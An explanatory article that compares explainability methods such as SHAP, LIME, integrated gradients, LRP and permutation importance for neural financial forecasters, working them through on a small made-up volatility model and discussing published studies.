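# Types of explanation for neural financial forecasters: feature importance, decision rules, time-series interpretation and visual dashboards compared

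## Financial forecasters and the four kinds of explanation

A financial forecaster is a trained model that uses past data to predict a future price, return, volatility or macroeconomic value. For decades, most such models were short statistical formulas whose coefficients showed what moved the forecast. Neural networks now make these predictions by passing the data through layers of weighted sums. They contain thousands, sometimes millions, of adjustable numbers, and hardly any of these means anything on its own. A portfolio manager or central bank economist who has to act on a forecast will want to know why the model produced it. Research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) offers many methods for answering, but "why" covers several different questions, and a method that answers one can fail to answer the others.

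### What the models forecast, and from what

Stock forecasters predict the next price, the return (the percentage change in price) or only the direction of the move. In *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, Döbelt (2026) trained networks to predict which companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, would beat the group's median return the next day. The inputs were each stock's last 60 daily returns. One version added the VIX (an index of expected market volatility), oil, gold and two interest-rate series. Other studies use trading volume, technical indicators or news text.

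Volatility is how widely a price moves over a period, usually expressed as an annualised percentage. To measure it for one day, researchers commonly square the return over each five-minute interval and add up the squares, which gives the day's realised variance. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) reports a daily variance of about 0.00025 for a typical US stock. Multiplying this by the roughly 252 trading days in a year and taking the square root gives an annualised volatility of about 25%. Traders and risk managers need volatility forecasts to value derivatives, divide up portfolios and set margins (*Information Flow and Market Risk*, 2026).

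Volatility persists: a turbulent day tends to follow other turbulent days. The main inputs are therefore its own lags, meaning the values of the series one or more periods before the forecast. The standard benchmark, the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model that Corsi published in 2009, uses nothing else:

$$\widehat{RV} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 RV_{\text{day}} + \beta_2 RV_{\text{week}} + \beta_3 RV_{\text{month}}$$

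The three inputs here are yesterday's realised variance and the average realised variance over the last 5 and the last 22 trading days. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) adds nine more, including the VIX, trading volume, an indicator for earnings announcement days, a short-term interest rate and an index of economic policy uncertainty.

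Macroeconomic forecasters work with slower series. *LGB+* (2026) covers six quarterly US series: inflation, GDP growth, unemployment, housing starts, industrial production and the gap between long and short interest rates. Forty years of quarterly data give 160 observations, very few for a neural network. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes one way to make up for the shortage, by training the network on a mix of real history and millions of artificial histories generated from economic theory.

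The networks come in three main types. A feed-forward network passes its inputs once through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The smallest one that Christensen and colleagues tried had only two units, in a single hidden layer. A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The best-known version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has gates that set how much of the old state to discard and how much new information to add. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant. A transformer processes the positions of a sequence together and computes attention weights, which set how much each position counts when the network combines information.

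With only the three HAR inputs, Christensen and colleagues' feed-forward networks cut the mean squared error of one-day volatility forecasts by 1% to 5% relative to HAR, depending on the network. With the nine extra inputs, the cut was roughly 6% to 11%. Brini tested nine large pretrained models, most of them transformers, on 50 assets without training them on those assets' series. Six did not beat a logarithmic version of HAR at any horizon, and the best model beat it by 1.6% at the daily horizon. For US inflation, an LSTM that Almosova and Andresen published in 2023 was about as accurate as a conventional seasonal model, according to *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026). Where a four-coefficient formula forecasts almost as well as a network, a user may reasonably prefer the formula to the network plus an explanation.

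Many published explanations in finance concern large ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. These models are also opaque, but findings about them do not automatically hold for neural networks.

### Why finance makes explanation hard

Daily returns contain very little signal. Brini describes them as close to white noise, and in 2021 the random forest that Döbelt used as a benchmark picked the right side of the median less than half the time. A flexible model will therefore fit some of the noise, and an explanation can accurately describe what the model learned even when the pattern does not exist in the market. However, a weak test score does not prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the gap between the fit a model achieves on limited data and the fit the true relationship would allow, and concludes that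 standard tests understate how predictable returns are. Volatility is much easier to forecast, so it is better suited to testing explanations.

The inputs are also correlated. Yesterday's variance enters all three terms of the HAR formula, and interest rates move with inflation. A model can often rely on either of two correlated inputs and forecast about equally well, so equally accurate models may have different explanations. Correlation also causes a problem for the many explanation methods that change one input while holding the rest fixed. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, warn that this can produce economic situations that could not occur. Suppose a method sets yesterday's volatility to 60 and leaves the five-day average at 10. That combination is impossible because yesterday alone would contribute 12 to the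 average, so the forecaster was never trained on anything like it.

The market also changes over time. Döbelt retrained the models each year and tested them on 27 successive years, from 1998 to 2024. The trading strategies' average returns fell after 2008, with 2020 a partial exception. One of the networks contained a term for each industry sector, which raised or lowered the score of every stock in that sector. In the model for 2007, energy received the largest boost and real estate the next largest, because both sectors had done well in the three training years. Energy stocks then returned about 37% in 2007, while real estate lost about 16%. The sectors' past gains accurately explained both boosts, but they were a good reason to buy only the energy stocks.

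### Four questions about a forecast

The division into four families comes from *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude, 2024), which calls them "XAI principles". The survey covers papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that forecast stock prices, volatility or macroeconomic indicators. It excludes credit scoring and loan approval, where the output is not a time series.

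Feature importance, also called attribution, scores each input by how much it contributed to a forecast or to the model's performance. Researchers in the field use it more than any other type of explanation, by a clear margin, and Arsenault and colleagues think this is because it resembles how an analyst weighs information. They caution that coefficients, attention weights and decision-tree scores are all called importance but may not measure the same thing.

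A decision rule states the conditions under which the model makes a particular forecast, in the form IF the inputs meet these conditions, THEN the model makes this forecast. Unlike importance scores, which show only how much each input matters, rules include thresholds, so they give some idea of what would have to change to alter the forecast.

Time-series interpretation concerns how a forecast depends on the past. It covers time importance, which is how much each earlier day or month contributed, and decomposition, which splits the forecast into pieces such as a trend, a seasonal pattern and short-term movement. Arsenault and colleagues put time importance under feature importance and give their third group the narrower name "trends". It makes sense to keep time importance and decomposition together, though, because both help an analyst understand the forecast in terms of time.

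Visual explanation differs from the other three kinds because it concerns how a person receives information rather than what the information is. A dashboard can include any of the other three and adds context to them. For example, it may plot importance scores beside the price history, recent news and the model's past errors.

The four kinds of explanation overlap. A decision tree provides rules and an importance score for each input, so Arsenault and colleagues list trees under both decision rules and feature importance.

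### Local or global, built-in or post-hoc

An explanation of any of the four kinds can be local, covering one forecast, or global, covering the model over a whole dataset. Researchers often produce a global explanation by averaging local scores over many days, usually the days in the training data. The average can mislead anyone who wants to understand a particular day, because an input that has no effect for months and then dominates the forecasts in a crisis will look minor. Arsenault and colleagues suggest that a portfolio manager who doubts one decision needs a local explanation, while a developer choosing inputs needs a global one.

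The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own parts, such as the coefficients of a linear formula or the sector terms in Döbelt's network. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, for instance altering an input and recording how far the forecast moves. A firm that already has a working model will usually use post-hoc methods, since the alternative is to rebuild the model.

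Reviews of this field use their basic terms inconsistently. Arsenault and colleagues call a model "interpretable" if it has a built-in explanation and "explainable" if the explanation is post-hoc. Their definition ignores complexity, so a deep network with an attention layer counts as interpretable, even though they grant that most researchers would call it a black box. More commonly, an interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow, such as a small linear model or a short decision tree. Arsenault and colleagues concede that nearly all the "interpretable" models in their survey would do badly by that standard. García-García and colleagues use a different distinction, describing methods that trace a forecast back through a network's layers as "intrinsic" because they use the network's internals, although someone still has to run them after training. Another review, *Explainable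 artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*, treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, because a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computes. Arsenault and colleagues endorse this argument and write that built-in explanations are faithful to the model by definition, but their own discussion of attention gives good reason to doubt that claim. If a network ends in a weighted sum of meaningful quantities, the weights do determine the forecast. If the readable part sits near the start, as in some LSTMs that weight their inputs before processing them, later layers can undo that weighting or make no use of it. Rudin's argument therefore applies to a complex network only to the extent that the readable part determines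 the forecast. "Built-in" and "post-hoc" are the safer terms because they indicate where an explanation comes from without implying whether it is true.

### The example forecaster

A small made-up model lets us compare the four families on the same forecast. It predicts volatility, in annualised percentage points, from three inputs: yesterday's volatility *d*, the average volatility *m* over the month before that, and yesterday's trading volume *v* as a multiple of its normal level.

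$$\text{forecast} = 4 + 0.4d + 0.4m + \begin{cases} 6 & \text{if } d > 25 \text{ and } v > 1.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first part resembles a HAR model without the weekly term, except that *m* leaves out yesterday, so the two volatility inputs share no data. The last part is a jump that occurs only when a turbulent day also has heavy trading. Unlike a plain linear formula, a neural network can represent this combination.

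Explaining a forecast also requires a baseline, a reference input to compare it with. Here the baseline is an ordinary calm day.

| | Baseline | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's volatility, *d* | 15 | 30 |
| Average of the month before, *m* | 15 | 20 |
| Volume relative to normal, *v* | 1 | 2 |
| Forecast volatility | 16 | 30 |

These levels are realistic, since across the 29 large US stocks that Christensen and colleagues studied, volatility averaged about 17% on the median day and 177% on the worst single day. The formula gives 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 at the baseline and 4 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 30 today. Every type of explanation must account for the extra 14 points.

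Given the formula, much of the answer is arithmetic. The rise in *d* adds 6 points through its coefficient, the rise in *m* adds 2, and the jump adds the remaining 6. But the formula stands in for a network whose inner workings the user cannot read. The user can enter numbers, record the resulting forecasts and, with the right software, measure how sensitive the output is to each input. An explanation would have to recover the coefficients, the thresholds and the existence of a jump from outside the network.

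Volume has no effect on any day when *d* is 25 or lower, so a global summary over a quiet year would rank it near zero. Yet today's forecast would be 24 instead of 30 if volume had been normal. Even a reader who has the formula cannot work out by arithmetic alone how much of the jump is due to *v* and how much to *d*, because neither would have triggered it without the other. Dividing a joint effect requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory, and the split depends on the rule chosen.

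## Feature importance for a single forecast

Several methods score each input's part in a single forecast, and their results differ even on a model as small as the example forecaster. They divide the 6-point jump between *d* and *v* differently, because the jump needs both a turbulent day and heavy trading.

Several of the methods only run the forecaster on altered inputs and compare the results. If each input can take either its baseline value or today's value, the example has eight possible forecasts:

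| Inputs at today's values | Forecast |
|---|---|
| none | 16 |
| *v* | 16 |
| *m* | 18 |
| *m*, *v* | 18 |
| *d* | 22 |
| *d*, *m* | 24 |
| *d*, *v* | 28 |
| *d*, *m*, *v* | 30 |

### Removal and added noise

Removal, also called ablation, returns one input to its baseline value, keeps the others at today's values and records how far the forecast falls. Without today's *d*, the forecast is 18 instead of 30, so *d* scores 12. *m* scores 2 and *v* scores 6 on the same test. The scores add up to 20, but today's forecast is only 14 points above the baseline. Removing either *d* or *v* cancels the 6-point jump, so this method counts the jump twice.

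Removal errs in the opposite direction when inputs can substitute for each other. If either a turbulent day or heavy trading could cause the jump on its own, removing one would leave the jump in place, and neither input would get any credit.

Added noise changes an input slightly instead of removing it. Raising *d* by 1%, from 30 to 30.3, adds 0.12 to the forecast. Raising *m* by 1% adds 0.08, and raising *v* by 1% adds nothing because volume is already well above its threshold. Noise therefore ranks *m* above *v*, the reverse of the ranking from removal. Both rankings are correct, because a small error in the volume figure would not change today's forecast, but a return to normal volume would lower it by 6 points.

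### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many copies of the case, changing several inputs at once, and runs the forecaster on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The simple model is a surrogate, a readable imitation of the forecaster, and its coefficients serve as importance scores.

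The eight rows above can serve as the altered copies. If a copy's weight halves for each input that differs from today, the best-fitting linear model assigns 10 points to *d*, 2 to *m* and 4 to *v*. Equal weights on all eight rows would give 9, 2 and 3. If nearly all the weight went to the rows closest to today, the scores would approach 12, 2 and 6, the same as those from removal. The forecaster does not determine how fast the weights should fall, so the user has to choose.

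Time series make the choice harder, because "close" could mean close in date or similar in recent history. García-García and colleagues warn that LIME's explanation can change drastically from one period to the next even when the forecaster is stable. They point to a variant, TS-MULE, that alters whole segments of a series instead of single points.

### Shapley values

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee turned it into SHAP, a method for explaining models. It averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can switch from their baseline values to today's values. Three inputs have six possible orders. In three of them, *d* switches before *v*, so *d* adds 6 points through its coefficient and *v* later adds 6 by setting off the jump. In the other three, *v* switches first and adds nothing, and *d* later adds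 12. The input *m* always adds 2. The averages are 9 for *d*, 2 for *m* and 3 for *v*, which add up to 14.

In general, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the forecast when only the inputs in *S* have today's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

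The even split of the jump follows from a convention that two inputs get equal credit for an effect that needs both. Changing volume alone would move today's forecast by either 6 points or nothing, so a reader who takes the 3 points as the effect of returning volume to normal will underestimate the change by half.

Naviglio and Lillo (2026) point out in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* that each Shapley value in a linear model is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, so a HAR model needs no special software. For a network, the number of forecasts needed to calculate exact values doubles with every extra input, so in practice people estimate them. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights that produce Shapley values. DeepExplainer is faster because it passes contributions back through the network's layers.

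### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the forecast changes as one input changes a little. Today's gradients are 0.4 for *d*, 0.4 for *m* and 0 for *v*, so they miss the jump, just as small amounts of noise do. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, collects the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to today's inputs:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

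Here *x* is today's input, *x′* is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at today's input. The method requires a smooth model, so we replace the example's jump with a steep slope, which is how a network with smooth units would represent it.

All three inputs now move together. Halfway along the path, volume passes its threshold of 1.5, but *d* has only reached 22.5, so the forecast does not jump yet. Two-thirds of the way along, *d* passes 25 and the forecast jumps by 6. Only *d* has a large gradient at that point, so *d* gets credit for the whole jump. The scores are 12 for *d*, 2 for *m* and 0 for *v*, which add up to 14. Volume gets no credit for the jump, although it could not have happened without volume passing its threshold.

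A small change in an input can also change the scores without changing the forecast. If today's volume had been 1.6 times normal instead of twice normal, the forecast would still be 30, but volume would cross its threshold last and the scores would become 6, 2 and 6.

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. *HMM-LSTM Fusion Model for Economic Forecasting* (2025), which explains an LSTM's inflation forecasts, uses 50 points to limit the computation. In the example, each of 50 steps moves *d* by 0.3. If the steep slope runs from 25 to 25.1, it falls between the steps at 24.9 and 25.2, and the scores come out as 6, 2 and 0. Users can catch this error by checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the two forecasts.

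### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the forecast and works back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the forecast, called its relevance, to the units below it in proportion to what they sent up:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here *z* is a unit's output and *w* is the weight on a connection. If a unit has a relevance of 9 and received 4 from one unit and 2 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 3 back to the second.

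LRP divides the whole forecast rather than its difference from a baseline. In the example, the final sum of 30 consists of 12 from *d*, 8 from *m*, 6 from the jump and a constant of 4. LRP splits the jump's 6 points between *d* and *v* according to the hidden units that produce the jump, so two networks with identical forecasts can have different relevance scores. When an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, the usual rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, so volume would score zero if a network used it only to open a gate for *d*.

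LRP has no single answer for the example, but the other methods do:

| Method | *d* | *m* | *v* | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 | Fall in the forecast if only this input returned to its baseline |
| 1% noise | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 | Effect of a small change in the input |
| LIME (weight halves per changed input) | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | Effect in a linear imitation fitted around today |
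| Shapley values | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 | Average effect over all orders of switching inputs |
| Integrated gradients | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 | Sensitivity added up as all inputs move together |

A trader who wants to know how today's forecast would have differed with normal volume needs the 6-point figure from removal. A risk manager who has to account for all 14 points without counting anything twice needs Shapley values or integrated gradients, though the two methods can attribute different amounts to volume.

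### Price, volume and recency in S&P 500 forecasts

*Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (Freeborough and van Zyl, 2022) applied four explainability methods to a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM and a GRU. Freeborough's dissertation of the same title (2022) describes the experiments in detail. Each network used 92 trading days of S&P 500 data to forecast the closing price seven days ahead. The data for each day included the opening, high, low, closing and adjusted closing prices, and the trading volume. The three networks were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 1.81% to 1.83%.

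To simulate removing a value, Freeborough replaced it with the average of the values before it, one value at a time. The last three days mattered most in all three networks, and volume consistently mattered less than the prices. The GRU also used much of the 92-day window, while the LSTM made little use of anything before day 78.

The noise test raised all six values of a single day by 1%, so it can compare the influence of different days but not that of price and volume. Nearly all the effect again came from the last three days. The GRU also responded somewhat to the first three days of the window. Freeborough suggests this is because the market's strength at the start of a financial quarter helps to predict prices. That explanation is doubtful because the window moves forward one day at a time, so its first day rarely falls at the start of a quarter.

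Integrated gradients also gave volume low importance, and showed whether each input raised or lowered the forecast. In the plain RNN, bands of days that raised the forecast alternated with bands that lowered it. Freeborough interprets this as random fine-tuning by a network that cannot retain older information. The network may instead have been calculating price changes, since subtracting an earlier price from a later one gives the two days opposite effects. The fourth method, permutation importance, shuffles an input's values to measure its importance globally rather than for a single forecast. By this measure, volume's share of importance was between 1.7% and 4.7%.

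The agreement between the methods is reassuring about the networks, but it provides little information about the market. A price seven days ahead is usually close to the latest price, so even a network that merely repeated the last close would have higher scores for recent days than for distant ones, and for prices than for volume. The results are also averages over many forecasts. Freeborough tried to show the scores for individual forecasts but found them too noisy, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know why the model made a particular forecast.

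Valensky and Mohaghegh, in *Evaluating Transparency*, ran SHAP and LIME on S&P 500 forecasters and also found volume unimportant. Their LSTM relied on the latest day. Their convolutional network, which passes small filters along the data, ignored the latest day and used the prices from two and three days back. Both methods gave this result. Valensky and Mohaghegh suggest that slightly older data may capture the pattern better, but the network's design may be the cause. The network pools neighbouring rows in pairs, and if the pooling layer drops an unpaired last row, the latest day could be lost. In that case the explanations would have exposed a fault in the network.

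### Relevance scores and correlations for stock factors

Nakagawa, Uchida and Aoshima (2018), in *Deep Factor Model*, trained feed-forward networks to forecast the next month's return for stocks in TOPIX, a Tokyo index of almost 2,000 companies. They sorted the inputs into five factors: risk, quality (such as return on equity), momentum (past returns), value (price relative to earnings or assets) and size. They then used LRP to explain the February 2016 forecasts for the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns. Quality and value accounted for more than half of the relevance, and size for little.

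Correlations between the factors and the predicted returns gave a different ranking. Value had the lowest rank correlation of the five, at 0.08, compared with 0.14 for size and 0.24 for momentum. Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that an investor could misinterpret the factors without LRP.

LRP relevance and correlation measure different things, so their disagreement does not show that LRP was right. Suppose value adds 5 points to the forecast for each of three stocks, while size adds 1, 2 and 3 points. Value supplies 15 of the 21 points, but the differences between the stocks come entirely from size. Value would rank first by relevance and size would rank first by correlation, and both rankings would be correct. Selecting only stocks with high forecasts also narrows the differences that a correlation can detect.

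A follow-up study, *Deep Recurrent Factor Model* (Nakagawa, Ito and colleagues, 2019), applied LRP to an LSTM for 500 large and mid-sized Japanese companies and found a different order of factors. For March 2015, value came first and size second, and a linear model ranked the factors in almost the same order. The companies, the month and the type of network all differ from the earlier study, so the cause of size's rise is unclear. Because each study explains only one month, they cannot support a claim in García-García and colleagues' review that the network's use of the value factor changed between recoveries and liquidity crises.

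The follow-up study also checked the relevance scores by using them to make forecasts and comparing these with the LSTM's own. The typical error was slightly higher, at 0.0991 compared with 0.0983 for the LSTM. The errors would have been identical if the scores had added up exactly to the LSTM's forecasts, so the explanation lost or distorted a small part of those forecasts.

### Returns from one trade to the next

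Naviglio and Lillo's study shows what local scores can reveal about a network that finds a real signal. They used trades in ten Nasdaq stocks from June 2024, excluding hidden orders, extreme values and the first and last half hour of each day. They trained feed-forward networks on the first half of the remaining data. The inputs were the last 20 returns and the last 20 signed volumes, which are positive when a buyer started the trade and negative when a seller did. On new data, the networks forecast the next return better than a linear model for nine of the ten stocks. For Apple, they explained 9.5% of the variation, compared with 6.4% for the linear model.

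SHAP scores from DeepExplainer were largest for the most recent trade. A purchase raised the forecast return and a sale lowered it, with the effect levelling off for large trades. A recent price rise tended to lower the next forecast. Naviglio and Lillo plotted the score for the last return against the last signed volume. The plot sloped, whereas a linear model's would be roughly flat, so the effect of the return depended on the volume. When the last trade had not moved the price, the network's forecast implied that the buying or selling pressure would continue, but if it had, the forecast implied that the pressure would weaken or reverse. As in the example forecaster, a single SHAP score hides this kind of joint effect, but a plot of many scores can reveal it.

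To test the patterns, they took averages directly from the market data. These had similar shapes, although the network exaggerated some asymmetries. They also wrote a short formula with the same shapes, and it beat the linear model and forecast about as well as the network. These two tests support the patterns much better than the scores alone could. The results also show that Freeborough's finding about volume does not carry over to other tasks. The direction of trading helps to forecast the next return, even if the amount of trading hardly helps to forecast a price level a week ahead.

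Importance scores may explain an output other than the final forecast. In *Neural Realized Measures*, Chan and Chan (2026) trained a small network to weight each five-minute price move in a measure of a cryptocurrency's daily volatility. A standard model such as HAR then turned that measure into a forecast. Their SHAP scores explain the weighting, such as the extra weight given to a move that was small compared with those around it, but not why the next day's forecast was high or low.

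### Correlated inputs

Suppose the example forecaster receives but does not use a fourth input, an options-based index that always moves exactly with *d*. A method that fills in missing inputs with baseline values gives the index a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged, which correctly describes the model.

Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing input based on the known inputs. Knowing the index is enough to know *d*, so the index now receives credit. The scores become 4 for *d*, 4 for the index, 2 for *m* and 4 for *v*. The score for volume rises from 3 to 4 even though the forecaster uses volume exactly as before. These scores describe the information each input carries, so an input that the network never uses can still receive credit. In an economic example from García-García and colleagues, the score for interest rates includes part of the effect of inflation.

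Standard KernelSHAP assumes that inputs are independent, according to the documentation of *shapr*, a software package that also offers the conditional version. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which uses feed-forward and GRU networks to estimate Singapore's current GDP growth, warns that integrated gradients can give correlated inputs partly redundant scores.

None of these methods removes the problem that equally accurate networks may rely on different correlated inputs. The five price series in the S&P 500 studies are nearly identical, so it means little that one network relies more on the closing price and another on the adjusted closing price. A low score shows only that the network hardly used the input, which may still have been informative.

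### Impossible combinations

Changing one input alone can also produce an impossible day, such as one whose high is below its low. Suppose an index traded between 98 and 102 today, and a method replaces the high with 95 from an earlier day. The network's forecast for such a day could be almost anything, but the method would still use the change in the forecast to measure the high's importance.

Removal, LIME and most versions of SHAP can all create days whose high is below their low. Freeborough's form of removal could do so after a sharp rise, when the average of earlier highs may be below the latest low, although he detrended the data first. Integrated gradients avoids this fault if the high is at least as large as the low at both ends of its straight path, because the same is then true at every point between them. But the path can pass through other impossible points, such as a day marked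 as 40% an earnings announcement day.

*Realised Volatility Forecasting* (2021) describes a neural network that forecasts volatility from news. The paper warns that applying SHAP to the full model can give high scores to words that are not in the input, so it applies SHAP only to the network's final block.

The simplest remedy is to change related inputs together, for example by replacing all of a day's prices with those of another real day. Recent time-series foundation models, which are large pretrained forecasters, allow a cleaner solution because they accept histories of any length and any set of extra inputs. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) computes Shapley values by withholding inputs instead of inventing replacements, which is impossible with a network that has a fixed number of inputs.

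### The choice of baseline

Shapley values and integrated gradients explain the difference between two forecasts, so the baseline determines what they explain. With a calm day as the baseline, *d* contributes most in the example. If the baseline is instead a day that was just as turbulent but had normal volume, with *d* at 30, *m* at 15 and *v* at 1, its forecast is 22, which leaves 8 points to explain. Both methods then attribute 2 points to *m*, 6 to *v* and none to *d*. The calm baseline suits someone who asks why the forecast is higher than usual, and the turbulent baseline suits someone who asks why it is higher than after other turbulent days.

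*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question clear. It also warns about baselines that never occur, such as an average of all conditions. In finance, the average of calm and crisis periods may resemble neither.

*TIMING* (2025) reports that people typically set the baseline to zero for time series. If they rescaled each input to have an average of zero, the baseline is the average. If they left volatility in percentage points, the baseline is a market in which prices never move. With the second baseline, integrated gradients would credit the example's *d* with 18 points, *m* with 8 and *v* with none, and most of this credit would explain why volatility is above zero.

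Freeborough's baseline replaces each value with the average of the previous 91, so it moves with the data. The scores show what each value adds beyond the recent average. This is sensible for a price series, but slow changes already in the average get little credit.

Sometimes an earlier forecast can serve as the baseline. Banks regularly rerun their stress-test and loan-loss forecasts with new data, and managers ask why the number changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the earlier run as the baseline, so the scores divide the actual change in the forecast among the inputs. An analyst explaining a daily volatility forecast could likewise use the previous day's forecast as the baseline.

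### Hundreds of lags

Freeborough's networks took 552 inputs, six values for each of 92 days. Calculating exact Shapley values for one forecast would require running the network on every subset of those inputs, and the number of subsets has 167 digits. Naviglio and Lillo's 40 inputs have about a trillion subsets. Shapley values can be estimated instead, but a list of 552 scores is still of little use to a portfolio manager.

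*Vector SHAP Values for Machine Learning Time Series Forecasting* (Choi, Shin and Shin, 2025) treats all the lags of a variable as a single player in the Shapley game, switching the variable's whole history on or off and giving it one score. In simulations, this was much faster than standard SHAP and gave similar results. The usual shortcut tries only a sample of the subsets, and its answers depend on the size of the sample, a dependence that the method also reduced.

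Choi and colleagues applied Vector SHAP to forecasts of realised volatility for KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, using the realised volatility of share indices from 16 countries. If each series had 22 daily lags, there would be 352 inputs and an unmanageable number of subsets. Grouping the inputs by country reduces the number of subsets to 65,536. Choi and colleagues also grouped the countries into Europe, North America and Asia. Each region's score was very close to the sum of its countries' scores, so a user could start with the three regions and then break one down by country without the totals changing much. Vector SHAP works with any machine-learning forecaster, and these results concern the effect of grouping, not neural networks in particular.

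The inputs' separate scores do not always add up to their score as a group. Suppose the example's jump also required *m* to be above 18. Today's forecast would still be 30, but three inputs would now share the jump, with 2 points each, so volume's score would be 2. If *d* and *m* formed one group called past volatility, the group and volume would get 3 points each. A variable with many lags can therefore get more credit when its lags are scored separately than when they are scored as a group.

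Users can also group inputs in other ways. The forecasting function in *shapr* (2025) lets them score each lag separately or each variable as a whole. Arsenault and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by financial themes that a portfolio manager would recognise, such as momentum or volatility. Any grouping hides the effects of the individual inputs. If yesterday's volatility raises the forecast by 5 points and last week's lowers it by 5, volatility scores zero, and the user cannot distinguish it from a variable that the network ignores.

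## What a model relies on and what makes it accurate

An input can have a large effect on a model's forecasts and still make them less accurate. Scores for single forecasts can't show this because they don't take the actual outcome into account. Over a whole dataset, "importance" can mean either the average size of an input's contributions to the forecasts or its contribution to their accuracy. Neither number shows how the forecast changes as the input increases.

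### Permutation importance

Suppose we test the example forecaster on two days, the calm baseline day and today. It forecasts volatility of 16 after the calm day and 30 after today. The actual values are 16 and 24, so the average error is 3 points.

We can measure how much the forecaster relies on each input by averaging the input's absolute Shapley values, so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel. This calculation does not use the outcomes. The Shapley values are all zero on the calm day. Today they are 9 for *d*, 2 for *m* and 3 for *v*, so the averages are 4.5, 1 and 1.5.

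Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, does use the outcomes. It shuffles one input's values among the days, keeps the trained model and the other inputs unchanged, and measures how much the error grows. With only two days, shuffling swaps the two values. Swapping the volumes leaves the calm day's forecast at 16 and lowers today's to 24, because the jump needs heavy trading. Both forecasts are then exactly right, so the average error falls from 3 to 0 and volume has an importance of −3. Swapping *d* gives forecasts of 22 and 18 and raises the average error to 6. Swapping *m* gives 18 and 28, and the average error stays at 3.

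| Input | Average size of Shapley values | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 4.5 | 3 |
| *m* | 1 | 0 |
| *v* | 1.5 | −3 |

Volume ranks second by reliance and last by accuracy. If volatility had instead been 30 after today, swapping the volumes would have raised the average error from 0 to 3, giving volume an importance of +3. A real test uses many more days and repeats the shuffle several times, so one surprising outcome matters less.

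García-García and colleagues point out that shuffling a time series destroys the link between one day's value and the next. Like other methods that change one input alone, shuffling can also create impossible combinations of inputs. It can overstate how much a firm needs an input, because a network trained without that input might do just as well with a close substitute. It also cannot explain the latest forecast, because it requires outcomes and that forecast's outcome is not yet known.

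### Shapley values for the error

Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) introduced the performance-based Shapley value in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*. It applies the Shapley formula to a model's loss, such as its absolute error, rather than to its forecast. The scores add up exactly, and the method works with any model and any loss function.

For today's forecast and an outcome of 24, the eight combinations of inputs have these errors:

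| Inputs at today's values | Forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 8 |
| *v* | 16 | 8 |
| *m* | 18 | 6 |
| *m*, *v* | 18 | 6 |
| *d* | 22 | 2 |
| *d*, *m* | 24 | 0 |
| *d*, *v* | 28 | 4 |
| *d*, *m*, *v* | 30 | 6 |

We count a fall in the error as a positive contribution. In two of the six possible orders, volume switches last and moves the forecast from 24, which is correct, to 30, adding 6 points of error. In one order it switches after *d* but before *m*, moving the forecast from 22 to 28 and the error from 2 to 4. In the other three orders it switches before *d* and changes nothing. Volume's average contribution is −14/6, or about −2.3. The same calculation gives 3.7 for *d* and 0.7 for *m*. Before rounding, the three scores add up to 2, which is the fall in the error from 8 at the baseline to 6 today.

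So volume added 3 points to the forecast but made it less accurate. If volatility had been 30 or higher, every increase in the forecast would have reduced the error, and the error scores would have been 9, 2 and 3, the same as the ordinary Shapley values. A single outcome is partly luck, so these scores are informative only when averaged over a long test period.

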